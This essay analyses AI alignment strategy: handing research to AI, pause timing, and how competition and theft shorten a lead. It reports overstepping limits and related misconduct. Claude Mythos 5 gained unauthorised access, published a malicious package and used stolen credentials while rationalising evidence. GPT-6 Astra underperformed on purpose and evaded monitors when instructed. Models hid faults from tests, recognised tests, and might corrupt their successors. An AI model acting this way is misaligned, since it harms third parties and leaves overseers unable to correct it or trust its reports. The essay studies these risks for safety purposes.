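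Carlsmith discusses a related worry, that alignment research makes AI think about human psychology, game theory and computer security. He replies that models trained on internet text have already been exposed to these topics, and he considers the extra risk worth taking. This answers the worry about exposure well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about skill, because the training is meant to make the AI reason better than it would by default. The case for the training depends on whether it improves safety research more than it improves evasion, and nobody has measured either effect.

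### Improvement or inheritance across generations

An AI might not need to be perfectly aligned before handoff if it makes its successors better aligned than itself. Greenblatt calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it builds are better in all three respects, without anyone taking over or causing a catastrophe along the way. The AIs would also have to remain open to correction by a group of people or a human institution, and each generation would have to be more open to it than the last.

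If each generation has a 2% chance of producing a disastrously misaligned successor, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 generations is about 33%. If the risk instead starts at 2% and halves with each generation, the total stays below 4% however many generations follow. A high but constant level of reliability is therefore not enough for a long series of successors.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to reach. Making later handoffs go well is an open-ended task whose results people cannot check effectively, so the AI has to be trustworthy on the kind of work where evidence of trustworthiness is hardest to get. It also has to keep up with rivals while doing this work. Partly for these reasons, he would hand over to AI only slightly above the minimum capability, which he expects to be less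 likely to scheme and easier to oversee than more capable AI. Without a basin, people could still delegate other tasks to AI, but they would need a different plan for aligning its successors.

Misalignment could instead pass from one generation of AI to the next, which Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned AI that helps build its successor could corrupt the training data, or the models that score answers during training, so that the successor is misaligned too. It could also sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The successor could then do the same with greater ability.

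Human review would probably not catch this at present. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. They also cite a trial in which each participant's AI agent had covertly been assigned an option to favour. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, although some would presumably have chosen it anyway.

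However, a misaligned AI does not automatically pass its goals on to its successor. If it cannot reliably shape the successor's goals, it may produce one that is loyal neither to people nor to its maker. Greenblatt and Larsen also note that distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, seems to remove many hidden backdoors. The cycle is so far a threat model. The incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite as warning signs involve AI agents trying to hack websites and companies. These incidents are serious, but they do not show that an AI has corrupted its successor.

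### Whether tests can detect misalignment

Both the basin and the upper edge of the window depend on whether developers can tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus". They cite Anthropic research on training a "reward seeker", an AI that pursues high scores in training instead of what its developers intend.

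The finding does not show that the production models were misaligned, or that every possible test would fail. A deliberately corrupted model may also differ from one that goes wrong by accident. Still, researchers need models with known faults to learn which tests work, and the ai2040 roadmap's methods against scheming rely heavily on such models.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows one way a model can pass standard tests without scheming. Researchers took versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in which narrow training on bad examples had caused much broader misbehaviour, then trained them on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to zero or nearly zero, but substantial misalignment returned when background instructions placed the models in a coding context. The corrective training had hidden the fault from the standard test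 without removing it. This is a particular concern for automated alignment research because much of it is coding.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines whether Claude models sabotage safety research, and how well they can distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished them slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one setting and about as well otherwise, though the study calls the methods for measuring test recognition nascent. It predicts that more capable models will recognise such tests more easily.

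#### Security incidents that audits did not predict

Anthropic has since investigated four incidents in which ordinary Claude models and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

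Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures. It then edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task.

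Pre-release audits had found milder forms of both faults, which Anthropic reported, but gave no warning that they could be this severe. The company had never run a test using a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added such a test, but thinks other gaps in its testing probably remain.

The incidents are not evidence of scheming, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that protect released products. But if an AI doing research explains away evidence that it should stop its task, it could also explain away signs that a successor is unsafe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that honest agents can also produce disastrously misleading assessments.

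In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

#### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also look for misalignment in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This can fail even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. One of Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

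OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages within ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

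OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but provide little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted. But the decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, which found less incriminating information in Astra's chain of thought than in those of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes another finding, that simply telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, said that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

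Astra's measured behaviour nevertheless improved. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the test in response to its agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The result is therefore good evidence of progress on a known failure, but weaker evidence about unknown ones.

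In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect weaker monitoring rather than better behaviour. Astra may well be more trustworthy than Sol, but developers are now less able to confirm it. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. If those methods arrive late, *V* could fall while the frontier rises, and developers would have to rely more on containment just as it becomes harder.

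## At what stage a delay buys the most

A company that can delay only once has to decide when. Its AI is fairly easy to contain early on, but adds little to the research. Each month of a later delay yields more research, but by then the AI is harder to verify and may already be dangerous. Some researchers would save the delay for the frontier. Others would stop before AI can automate AI research, or hold AI near the level of top human experts for years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much time there will be.

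### Saving the delay for the frontier

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, advises a responsible company to scale quickly until AI makes research about three times as fast. Before that point, a delay uses up the company's lead and gains little. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a month's delay at that point adds only 0.16 research-years. A month's delay when AI makes research ten times as fast adds 0.83, more than five months would add at the earlier stage.

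Companies may not have much longer to follow this advice. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. That would take about 2.6 times as much labour if research output grows with the two-thirds power of labour, and about 7 times if it grows with the one-third power. So at least one leading company may already be near or past a threefold speed-up in labour.

Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, for a company with a lead of 1–12 months, has four phases:

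- **Preparation** lasts until AI makes research labour three times as fast.
- **Mitigation and elicitation** begins at that point. The company contains AIs that might be scheming and gets as much safety work out of them as it can.
- **The pause** begins when AI reaches the minimum capability for handoff. The company stops scaling and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy and good at safety work.
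- **After handoff**, the AIs manage the development of their successors with whatever lead remains.

The pause comes this late because AI labour is more productive by then, and because researchers can study systems much closer to the ones they worry about. A method that removes scheming from a weak model may fail on an AI that is better at hiding its aims. Greenblatt and Larsen would usually not scale any further before handoff, because they expect human understanding to limit progress at that stage, and a smarter AI would mostly be waiting for people to catch up.

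This reasoning assumes that the danger before the pause is small compared with the danger after it. Suppose an early pause gives a 40% chance of eventual success, and a late one gives 50% if the company reaches it safely. The late pause is then better only if the chance of disaster along the way is below 20%. A company could also miss the right moment to pause. If overall AI progress were ten times as fast as with human researchers, a company that took two weeks to recognise the threshold would overshoot it by 20 weeks of progress at the human pace.

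Greenblatt and Larsen list several cases in which they would slow down earlier. The company might be unable to contain its AI until it reaches the minimum for handoff, although Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control to save time for the later stage. The company might have a lead long enough to pause twice. Or its security might be so poor that its rival advances mainly by stealing its models and algorithms. Slowing down would then slow the rival too, and the company could match the pace the rival could keep on its own.

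They would scale beyond the minimum if the company could safely get more work out of smarter AIs, or if it could reliably prevent scheming at higher capability levels but hadn't finished preparing for handoff. A company might also need more capable AI for a strategy other than handoff, such as enhancing human intelligence. In a more desperate case, a company's leaders keep scaling whatever its safety team says, and the team may have to wait for more capable AI before it can finish even basic preparations.

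They don't expect companies to follow the roadmap. They guess that companies will scale past the thresholds too quickly and put off a deliberate handoff until people are too slow to follow what the AIs are doing and have, in practice, handed over without deciding to. The roadmap is advice on how to use a lead of a few months, but they think that lead is so short that a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably still be the most likely outcome even if a company did everything they recommend.

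### Stopping before AI can do the research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, propose a much earlier halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, and it could last for decades.

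The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Governments would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could make AI more capable without larger training runs. People could keep using existing AI, so the research multiplier would not fall all the way back to 1.

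Advocates of automated alignment research object that a decades-long pause is unnecessary if AI can do a century's worth of work in months. In MIRI's reply, Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially. But because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that can last if the problem turns out to be very hard, though world leaders could end it sooner. Scher and colleagues also want time for other problems, including misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which would probably take governments years to address even if AI solved alignment quickly.

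Supporters of a shutdown also object to building automated researchers at all. AI that can automate AI research could set off a rapid and uncontrollable rise in capabilities, and they see no sign that developers will know how to align the resulting systems. They tend to think that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to rely on. If so, the large multipliers from automation are never safely available, and the only way to get more alignment research is to give human researchers more time.

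One critic of the proposal replied that alignment research needs more than serial human time. It also needs computing power, money, talented researchers and capable AI, both to help with the work and to experiment on. The critic agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but denied that this was certain. If alignment can be solved sooner, a ban that also slows alignment research could waste much of the time it adds.

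How much a delay buys depends on how much AI speeds up research at that stage. Suppose a halt lasts 20 years and existing AI tools double the pace of research. That adds 40 years of research at today's pace, as much as four years with a 10-fold speedup or about five months with a 100-fold one. Someone who expects AI to safely speed up research 100-fold will think the long halt is extremely wasteful. But if one necessary step takes ten years regardless of how much labour is available, only the 20-year halt is long enough to complete it. The calculation also counts only today's researchers, though universities could train many more in 20 years.

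The two sides may be closer than this in practice. An international body that enforced a halt could still make exceptions, for example by giving alignment researchers more computing power for an experiment if independent experts confirmed the need. One defender of the MIRI approach expects a deal to take at least a year and more likely three, and expects AI by then to be about as capable as people can safely allow. On that view, stopping "before automation" and stopping "at the highest safe level" would halt AI at nearly the same level of capability, and researchers could do a great deal with the AI they already had.

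An early halt can also make the later stages shorter. If factories keep building more and better chips for 20 years while AI capabilities stand still, progress could be much faster once the halt ends or collapses. Developers would then have less time at the stage where AI is most useful for alignment research. Governments could avoid this by also limiting chip production and chip research. If AI development then restarted with less computing power than today, it would be slower, and that stage would last longer than it would have without the halt.

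### Holding AI near the level of top experts

*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes a very long delay inside the window. It recommends a course of action called Plan A but does not predict that anyone will take it. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The six authors include Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

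Scott Alexander explains the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote small parts of the plan's text but speaks only for himself in the post. Under the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in the late 2020s and begin inspecting each other's data centres. In the early 2030s they train more capable AI together, under a ceiling that they raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of top human geniuses and use these AIs to work on alignment and many other problems. Around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control of the most dangerous levers of government, such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

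Alexander says the countries would spend about ten years with AI at the level of top human geniuses, but a pause from the mid-2030s to 2040 would last only about five. Ten years better matches the whole delay, from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, billions of AIs work on alignment, and Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years. Even if it took a million of those to match one year of progress by today's field, ten billion would equal 10,000 such years, far more than the 25 to 125 in the LessWrong estimate. If the amount of labour were the only limit, the countries could finish in weeks.

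The work takes years because much of it has to happen in order, and people have to trust each step before starting the next. At first the AIs may not be fully aligned, so people rely on containing them. The data centres have so little bandwidth that copying an AI's weights out over the network would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the AIs do. Early research is meant only to make the AIs trustworthy enough for more research. Later, people have to decide what values the AIs should have and how far they should obey governments. The 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the aim as a cautious decade in which the countries solve alignment and also spread the technology's power widely.

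The long hold also helps if human checking caps the multiplier. If people must do a tenth of the work, the multiplier is at most ten, so five years yields at most 50 research-years, which is still within the LessWrong estimate, while three months yields at most 2.5. AI 2040's long hold could therefore succeed with a multiplier that would almost certainly be too low for a short pause.

Alexander gives several reasons not to hold for much longer than a decade or two:

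- The agreement could collapse. Russia suspended the New START arms control treaty in 2023, and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
- Either country could cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the remaining 1.5%.
- Training gets cheaper. Once a small laboratory can train a dangerous AI, nobody can verify an agreement.
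- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while the world waits for AI that could help to prevent them.

A supporter of Plan A also reports that similar agreements often broke down in his group's war games. These arguments put only a loose upper limit on the delay, because the estimate for the hidden chips depends on how fast software improves in secret, and two treaties are a small sample.

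Containment also has to work for the whole delay. A 1% annual chance of a catastrophic escape adds up to about 5% over five years, and a 5% annual chance adds up to about 23%. A longer delay gives people more time to improve the safeguards, but it also gives billions of very capable AIs more time to find a weakness. Stopping somewhat below the level of top geniuses could therefore be better, even if each month then produced less research.

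Alexander thinks further delay becomes much less risky after the AIs take over the most dangerous levers, because aligned AIs would prevent many of the disasters that could otherwise happen during the wait. If they said they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, he would give them that time. A company with a few months' lead would still lose ground with every extra week, because its rivals keep advancing after the handoff.

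### How the available lead changes the plan

These proposals differ partly because they address different situations. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts these situations by how much political will there is and how much lead it gives.

| Plan | Lead for safety work | Who provides it | What they would attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Countries working closely together | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled rise in capabilities |
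| B | 1–3 years | The US government | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading AI company | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly crude handoff |
| D | Almost none | A small team inside a company | Get what research they can from AI with limited computing power, and prepare a handoff that might be safe |

In a fifth case, Plan E, almost nobody makes a serious effort, so the priority is to create the political will for one of the other plans. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates, and extra time explains only part of the difference. A world that can agree to wait ten years probably also has more careful companies, better security and more money for safety research, so giving ten years to a careless company would not reduce its risk to 7%.

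A ten-year lead lets people try things that a short one rules out. Greenblatt thinks a huge effort with powerful AI could achieve whole brain emulation in 3–5 years, though with very low confidence in the figure. Human minds running at computer speed could then do the research that is hardest to check, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement about it. Emulation fits within Plan A, but the roadmap describes it as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

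With less time, people have fewer choices about when to pause. Under Plan B, a government might be able to pause once before AI becomes dangerous and again before handoff. Under Plan C, a company that uses its few months early has none left when AI labour is most useful. Under Plan D, the safety team cannot make the company pause, so its best option is to be ready to use each more capable model as soon as it appears.

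Greenblatt concluded that safety efforts should mainly go towards improving Plans C and D. This is reasonable if long leads are unlikely, but Plan A would reduce the risk so much that even a small increase in its probability could be worth a lot. For instance, if Plan C carried a 30% risk and Plan A a 7% risk, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan C to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 2.3 points. Reducing Plan C's own risk from 30% to 25% would achieve less unless people had at least a 46% chance of following Plan C.

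### Dividing a lead of a few months

Under Plan C, the company's lead is the time until a reckless rival starts an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. The company has to divide that time between training more capable AI, testing and aligning it, and letting it work after handoff. The LessWrong post on Greenblatt's reasoning describes the company as balancing the danger that its own AI might take control against the danger that the AI might do too little work to deal with the rival in time.

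Longer training gives the company a more capable AI, which can do more after handoff. But that AI also has less time left to work, is better at scheming, and may be more likely to scheme. More testing makes the company less likely to hand over to a schemer, though it doesn't make a schemer less capable. The post therefore favours stopping training at a fairly low level of capability and handing over fairly early.

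That conclusion could be wrong in several ways. Larger models might scheme less if they learn from fewer examples, because people could then check each example more carefully. Handing over early also has a downside that the post's simple model leaves out. A disaster after one month is worse than a disaster after six, because governments might act or the rival might stumble in the extra five months. But the risk of theft is a reason to hand over sooner, because a rival that steals the AI could erase most of the lead overnight.

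#### When waiting forces more scaling

A company that hands over to AIs too late can find that it needs a more capable AI but loses more time by training one. Suppose the AIs must complete 25 research-years of work before the rival becomes dangerous. With three months left, they need a multiplier of 100. If testing overruns by a month, they need 150. The company then has to train a more capable AI, and if that takes another month, the new AI has only one month left and needs a multiplier of 300.

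Each round also produces an AI that needs more testing than the last, when there is less time to test it. To avoid this, the company has to work out in advance the latest date it can hand alignment research over to an AI, and stop scaling while its current AI could still finish that research. If it misses that date, it may do better to seek more time in other ways, such as asking the government to restrain the rival, than to train an AI it cannot test.

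#### The lead the AIs need afterwards

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests measuring the extra effort of keeping each new generation of AIs aligned as months of lead. This is the lead the AIs need to get safely to the end of a software intelligence explosion, or to the point where they can easily stabilise the situation. He uses three months as an example.

Suppose the AIs could reach that point in two weeks by working only on capabilities, and that progress is proportional to effort. If alignment takes as much effort as capabilities, they need four weeks in total, which requires two extra weeks of lead time. If alignment takes ten times as much, they need 22 weeks, which requires nearly five extra months. An extra month would be enough only if alignment took at most about twice as much effort as capabilities.

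The AIs don't need all of this lead on the first day, because they could gain more time by negotiating with rivals, influencing policy or sharing methods that make other companies' AI safer. At each level of capability, they only have to gain time as fast as they use it. This is harder after a poor handoff. If the first AIs do mediocre alignment work, or need many copies to check one another, everything afterwards takes longer, so some of the time spent on preparation is recovered later.

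Greenblatt's estimate of a better than 90% chance with about one month of lead assumes that the hardest step has already succeeded. His essay mostly sets aside scheming, although he thinks avoiding it is a large part of the difficulty. It also assumes that nothing else makes the tests of the AIs' behaviour seriously misleading. A 90% chance after a good handoff becomes 45% overall if the chance of a good handoff is 50%, and 18% if it is 20%.

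The earlier stage also seems to need much more time. Greenblatt thinks building the tests and improving the AIs would probably be a mess if people had only a few months, because the work depends on human judgement that AI can't easily speed up. A few years would make it much easier. So even someone who accepts the 90% can't conclude from his estimate that a one-month delay is enough.

A company may do best to spend most of its lead before the handoff and keep a little for afterwards. Suppose it has a five-month lead. If it prepares for four months, it has a 50% chance of a good handoff, and its AIs then have a 90% chance of success with the remaining month, for 45% overall. Preparing for all five months might raise the chance of a good handoff to 55%, but if the AIs had only a 60% chance with no lead left, the overall chance would drop to 33%. Preparing for only three months might give 40%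 and 95%, or 38% overall. Greenblatt and Larsen also recommend spending most of the lead, but not all of it, before the handoff.

#### A six-month lead spent three ways

The following example compares three companies, each with a rival that will start an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in exactly six months. All of the numbers are illustrative:

- With existing AI, alignment research runs twice as fast as with human researchers alone. This continues while a company trains a more capable model.
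- Once AI reaches the minimum for handoff, the multiplier is 10. Scaling further does not raise it, because people still have to check the work.
- After handoff, the multiplier is 100 for AI at the minimum level and 300 for the more capable AI that two further months of training would produce.
- A good handoff takes three research-years of preparation, and the AIs then need five more to keep their successors aligned.

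| | Stop at once | Stop at the minimum for handoff | Keep scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| Testing and alignment before handoff | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Work after handoff | None | 1 month | 2 months |
| Research-years before handoff | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Research-years after handoff | 0 | 8.3 | 50 |

Only the company that stops at the minimum for handoff meets both requirements. The company that keeps scaling gets by far the most research in total, but it hands over to a more capable AI after less than half of the necessary preparation. If that AI is scheming, the 50 research-years may be worthless or harmful. Adding up research-years is therefore a poor way to choose between schedules unless the work before handoff is counted separately.

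The company that stops at once runs out of time before it has an AI capable of taking over the research, but it could still give its findings to whoever does reach the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen consider having a responsible company let its rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety. Doing so would also show governments that the company takes the danger seriously. But they doubt a company's leaders would agree to this, and a reckless rival might not use the findings properly.

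The result depends heavily on how much preparation a good handoff takes. If one research-year is enough, the company that keeps scaling meets both requirements too, and its AIs have far more room for error afterwards. If preparation takes ten research-years, all three companies fail. At a multiplier of 10, those ten research-years would take almost a year. With a month of training before and a month of work after handoff, a company would need a lead of about 14 months.

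Slower checking has a similar effect. If people can achieve a multiplier of only 5 before handoff, the company that stops at the minimum completes 1.8 research-years of preparation instead of 3.5. To reach three research-years, it would need nearly seven months of testing and alignment, which is longer than its entire lead.

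## How competition shortens the window, and what can lengthen it

A company's extra time is limited by its lead over rivals, and competition affects both the size of that lead and how the company uses it. Rivals may be so close that any pause lets them overtake. To stay ahead, a company may put nearly all its AI researchers and chips to work on capabilities. It may also drop human checks on the work because they slow it down. Or a rival may steal or copy its AI and catch up without doing the research. These problems need different remedies. Better security, for instance, doesn't help if a company uses its whole lead to build a more capable model.

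### When a rival is close behind

A pause delays the arrival of more dangerous AI only until the nearest rival catches up.

Public scores suggest that the leading American companies are sometimes only weeks apart. On the Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI, a research group, Google took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. By late November 2026, Anthropic had the top public model on a different index, and other American companies ranked between it and the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. But these scores cover only released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the two companies are.

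Better estimates exist for the gap between closed models and open ones (whose weights anyone can download) and for the gap between American and Chinese models. The table draws on Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also includes estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and by the Chinese company DeepSeek, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

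| Comparison | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and open models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Closed and Chinese open models, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| US and Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| The frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's estimate | about 8 months | CAISI |
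| The frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's estimate | 3–6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| US and Chinese models, December 2026 | 6–7 months | ChinaTalk |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, but they differ on the trend. The British figures show the gap narrowing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI sees it widening, while an independent index shows it holding fairly steady. Accounting for unreleased models would add about two months to the American lead, according to ChinaTalk.

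A company can be first at one task and far behind at another, so topping a benchmark does not mean it has a lead of months. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 went straight to first place on a popular coding leaderboard. Within days, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it had scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, where the top American models averaged 76.2%.

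Converting scores into months is also unreliable. OpenAI's o3 beat Google's earlier record by 2.4 points, which is about two months of progress at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, but the two releases were only 16 days apart. Epoch AI's measure puts open models four months behind, but their 8-point gap would take about seven months to close at the same rate. The lead that matters for a pause is the time a rival would need to build AI as dangerous as the leader's, which depends on the rival's chips, staff and unreleased models as well as its published scores.

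Automation doesn't necessarily shrink a lead measured in calendar time. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path seven months later. Once the leader automates its research, it may make ten months' worth of progress every month and pull further ahead in capability. If the leader then stops, the rival still needs seven months to reach the same point, because it first has to build its own AI researchers. The earlier calculation, in which a one-year lead shrinks to 1/*c* years, assumes that the rival already has AI that speeds up its research just as much. A rival could get such AI early by stealing it or by using models the leader has released.

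In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, the leading American company is about two months ahead of a Chinese rival when it finds signs that its best AI is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps using the AI, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company restricts the AI, catches it lying, shuts it down and trains a more transparent replacement, while the government gives the company other American companies' chips to preserve its lead. The scenario illustrates how much can depend on whether a company uses its lead to slow down, but it isn't evidence that two months would be enough, because its writers decided how well the pause would work.

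### When AI labour and chips go to capabilities

A company can have a comfortable lead and still do little alignment research with it. Chips used for alignment research can't be used at the same time to build the next model. If the company expects a rival to release a better product soon, using those chips for capabilities brings benefits sooner. The alignment multiplier then stays low, even though the company's AI could support a higher one.

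Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its current compute would probably make less progress than it does today. So a large alignment team, human or AI, is a poor substitute for a share of the compute.

Companies could prevent this by committing a fixed share of compute to alignment, but OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got close to its promised 20%. Outsiders would need to check such a commitment, and so far they can't. METR's assessment of Anthropic was originally going to include a check of how much compute the company uses for safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

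Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly describes "pacing" as moving resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. This shift uses up a lead gradually. Suppose a company uses 90% of its compute for capabilities and 10% for alignment, and output is proportional to compute. If it raises alignment's share to 30%, alignment research triples and capabilities research slows by 22%. The company then loses about a week of its lead every month to a rival that keeps up the company's old pace. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last more than two and a half years, and a one-month lead about four and a half months.

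On these assumptions, the gradual shift produces exactly as much extra alignment research as stopping capabilities work and moving everything to alignment until the rival catches up. If returns diminish, the gradual shift produces more. But the company's AI keeps getting more capable during the shift, so the company could leave the window before its lead runs out.

### When people are the slowest step

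Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue that competition will push people out of the research process. As automation advances, keeping the remaining human steps slows a company down more, and the delay matters most when a rival is close. AI companies expect that an early advantage in using AI to build AI could grow into a lasting lead, so even a short wait for human approval looks risky.

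A company can close the window by dropping its checks, even if the AI hasn't changed. It then has to trust the AI, whether or not it has evidence that it should. People at the leading companies already review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do internally. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent that works 50 times as fast as a person could do about three weeks of human work in that time.

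The 0.01% figure does not prove that competition caused companies to drop checks. No company could read everything its agents write, and reading a tiny share might be enough if monitors reliably picked out the dangerous cases. People also still set the broad direction of research and make major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The evidence that they have stopped reviewing routine work is much stronger than the evidence that they have given up these decisions.

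A company could protect the important checks by listing the decisions that only people may make, and by testing whether reviewers notice flaws it has planted. Officials in the United States already test airport screeners this way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images. But a company that keeps slow checks falls behind rivals that drop theirs. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want government to set a minimum standard for reporting how much companies have handed over to AI. Such reports would let officials see the checks disappearing, but only a requirement to keep the checks would remove the advantage of dropping them.

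Cheaper checks would also help. OpenAI estimates that its expanded automated monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That increase is noticeable, but a company with a few months' lead could accept it.

### When a rival steals or copies the leader's work

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the leader's automated researchers without developing them. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights well before the decisive choice. Stolen research methods save time too, but the thief still has to train a model with them.

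Theft does the most damage to a leader that has paused. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk. A Chinese lab that stole an American model could therefore run only about a sixteenth as many copies, and the American lab would soon pull ahead again if it kept working. If the American lab paused, the Chinese lab would overtake it despite progressing more slowly.

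Developers can also copy rivals partially and continuously, for example by using distillation to learn from their models. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Followers can learn which techniques work, buy last year's training data for much less, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's compute advantage alone should give it a lead of about 13 months over China, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. The evidence for the second estimate is scarce, and includes DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

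American companies have started to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious users. Anthropic thinks this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI reports that testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But distillers can still see a coding agent's actions when its reasoning is hidden, and they can test whether its code works. China also seems to have copied most in coding, the skill that automated AI research needs most. Distillation may therefore speed up Chinese capabilities research more than the average gap suggests.

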